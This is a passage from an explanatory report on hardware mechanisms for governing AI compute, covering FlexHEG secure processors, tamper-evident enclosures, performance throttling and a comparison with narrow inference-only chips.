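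The secure processor runs ordinary software, so its owners and regulators could agree on new rules after the chip was sold, such as a limit on the size of training runs. Each processor would attach a signed receipt to its results, stating how many operations had gone into them. Before combining results from other chips, it would add up the receipts and refuse if the total was above the limit. Because the receipts travel with the results, the limit would also apply to a run spread over thousands of small sites, as long as all of their chips had the device.

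Petrie and colleagues proposed two ways to address the fear that such rules would only get stricter. The processor would accept an update only if enough members of a fixed group had signed it. Owners could also be allowed to return permanently to a basic set of rules that limited only how many chips could work together.

Whether FlexHEG limits kind, speed or access depends on the rules that the parties load. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider building it into new accelerators, adding it to existing ones, or changing only firmware or software. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) would also allow several chips to share one enclosure. This design is probably quicker to develop, but an attacker who opened the enclosure would get several chips at once.

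Companies already sell sealed enclosures for small cryptographic processors, certified at the highest level of the relevant American standard. GPUs are harder to enclose because they give off much more heat. Petrie and colleagues calculate that 700 watts passing through a copper wall two centimetres thick would make the chip 42 °C hotter than the outside, which a GPU could tolerate. In 2024 they were working on a prototype that was not meant to be fully secure and would cost less than $5,000, mostly for the AI chip.

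Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready to fit to existing chips after less than two years of design and testing. Ansari rates the approach as needing research and development, and notes that nobody has published how much a chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through another processor. It is also unknown whether a state could open the best enclosures without setting them off. Ansari argues that the seal does not have to be unbreakable, because it may be enough, as with nuclear inspections, for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find. That standard is reasonable for a treaty between countries that admit inspectors, but too weak if a single violation would be catastrophic.

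### Turning the speed down

A regulator could also slow a running chip instead of stopping it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026), a Princeton study from July, tested this on a simulated Nvidia A100. Shrinking the chip's shared cache to an eighth of its size cut the speed of a calculation typical of reading prompts by 80% but barely affected text generation. Making the cache take eight times as long to respond slowed text generation by 80% and left prompt reading almost unchanged. The extra circuits would be negligible on a GPU. Unlike an export threshold, they would leave the chip at full speed until someone triggered them, and unlike an off-switch, they would let other programs keep running. The study assumes that nobody can alter the circuits or forge the trigger, and it does not address how to detect a dangerous model. Even if all of that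 works, the mechanism would only limit speed, and only on chips that have it. An 80% cut makes the model five times slower, but the programming task measured earlier could take only about 2.4 times as long, because up to 65% of its time went on running code.

### Supervised chips compared with narrow ones

| Proposal | What it limits | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Export thresholds | Buyers' access to fast chips | In force |
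| Slow links between pods | Speed of large training runs | Near-term with outside equipment, speculative on the chip |
| Approved programs | Kind, by permission | Needs research and development |
| Expiring licences | Access to a working chip, or its speed | Needs research and development |
| FlexHEG | Whatever its current rules forbid | Needs research and development |
| Throttling | Speed | Simulated |

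All of these proposals leave the chip itself general-purpose. Export thresholds and slow links impose external restrictions on it, and the others put it under supervision. FlexHEG adds another general-purpose computer to do the supervising. The narrow alternatives are inference-only chips and chips with one model built in.

Supervision is easier to adjust than a narrow chip, whose limits are fixed when it is made and are the same for every user. If a new danger appears, the authority can change a rule on supervised chips that people already own, and it can permit a hospital to do something that it forbids to others. But a supervised chip keeps all of its abilities, so a stolen signing key could be used to lift the restrictions on every chip that accepts its signatures.

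Either approach works only if most of the available chips have the restriction. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to reach enough chips. Unrestricted chips sold in the meantime would keep working. The leverage to require such features comes from the small number of companies that can make advanced chips. Ansari warns that this leverage could weaken during those years as China builds up its own chip industry.

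Chips that supervise how they are used will probably be more widely adopted than deliberately narrow chips, because owners would give up less. A company that accepted FlexHEG could still train and run any model the rules allowed, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that governments confident in such monitoring might let the company sell chips to more countries. With narrow chips, a company would have to buy new ones whenever its needs changed.
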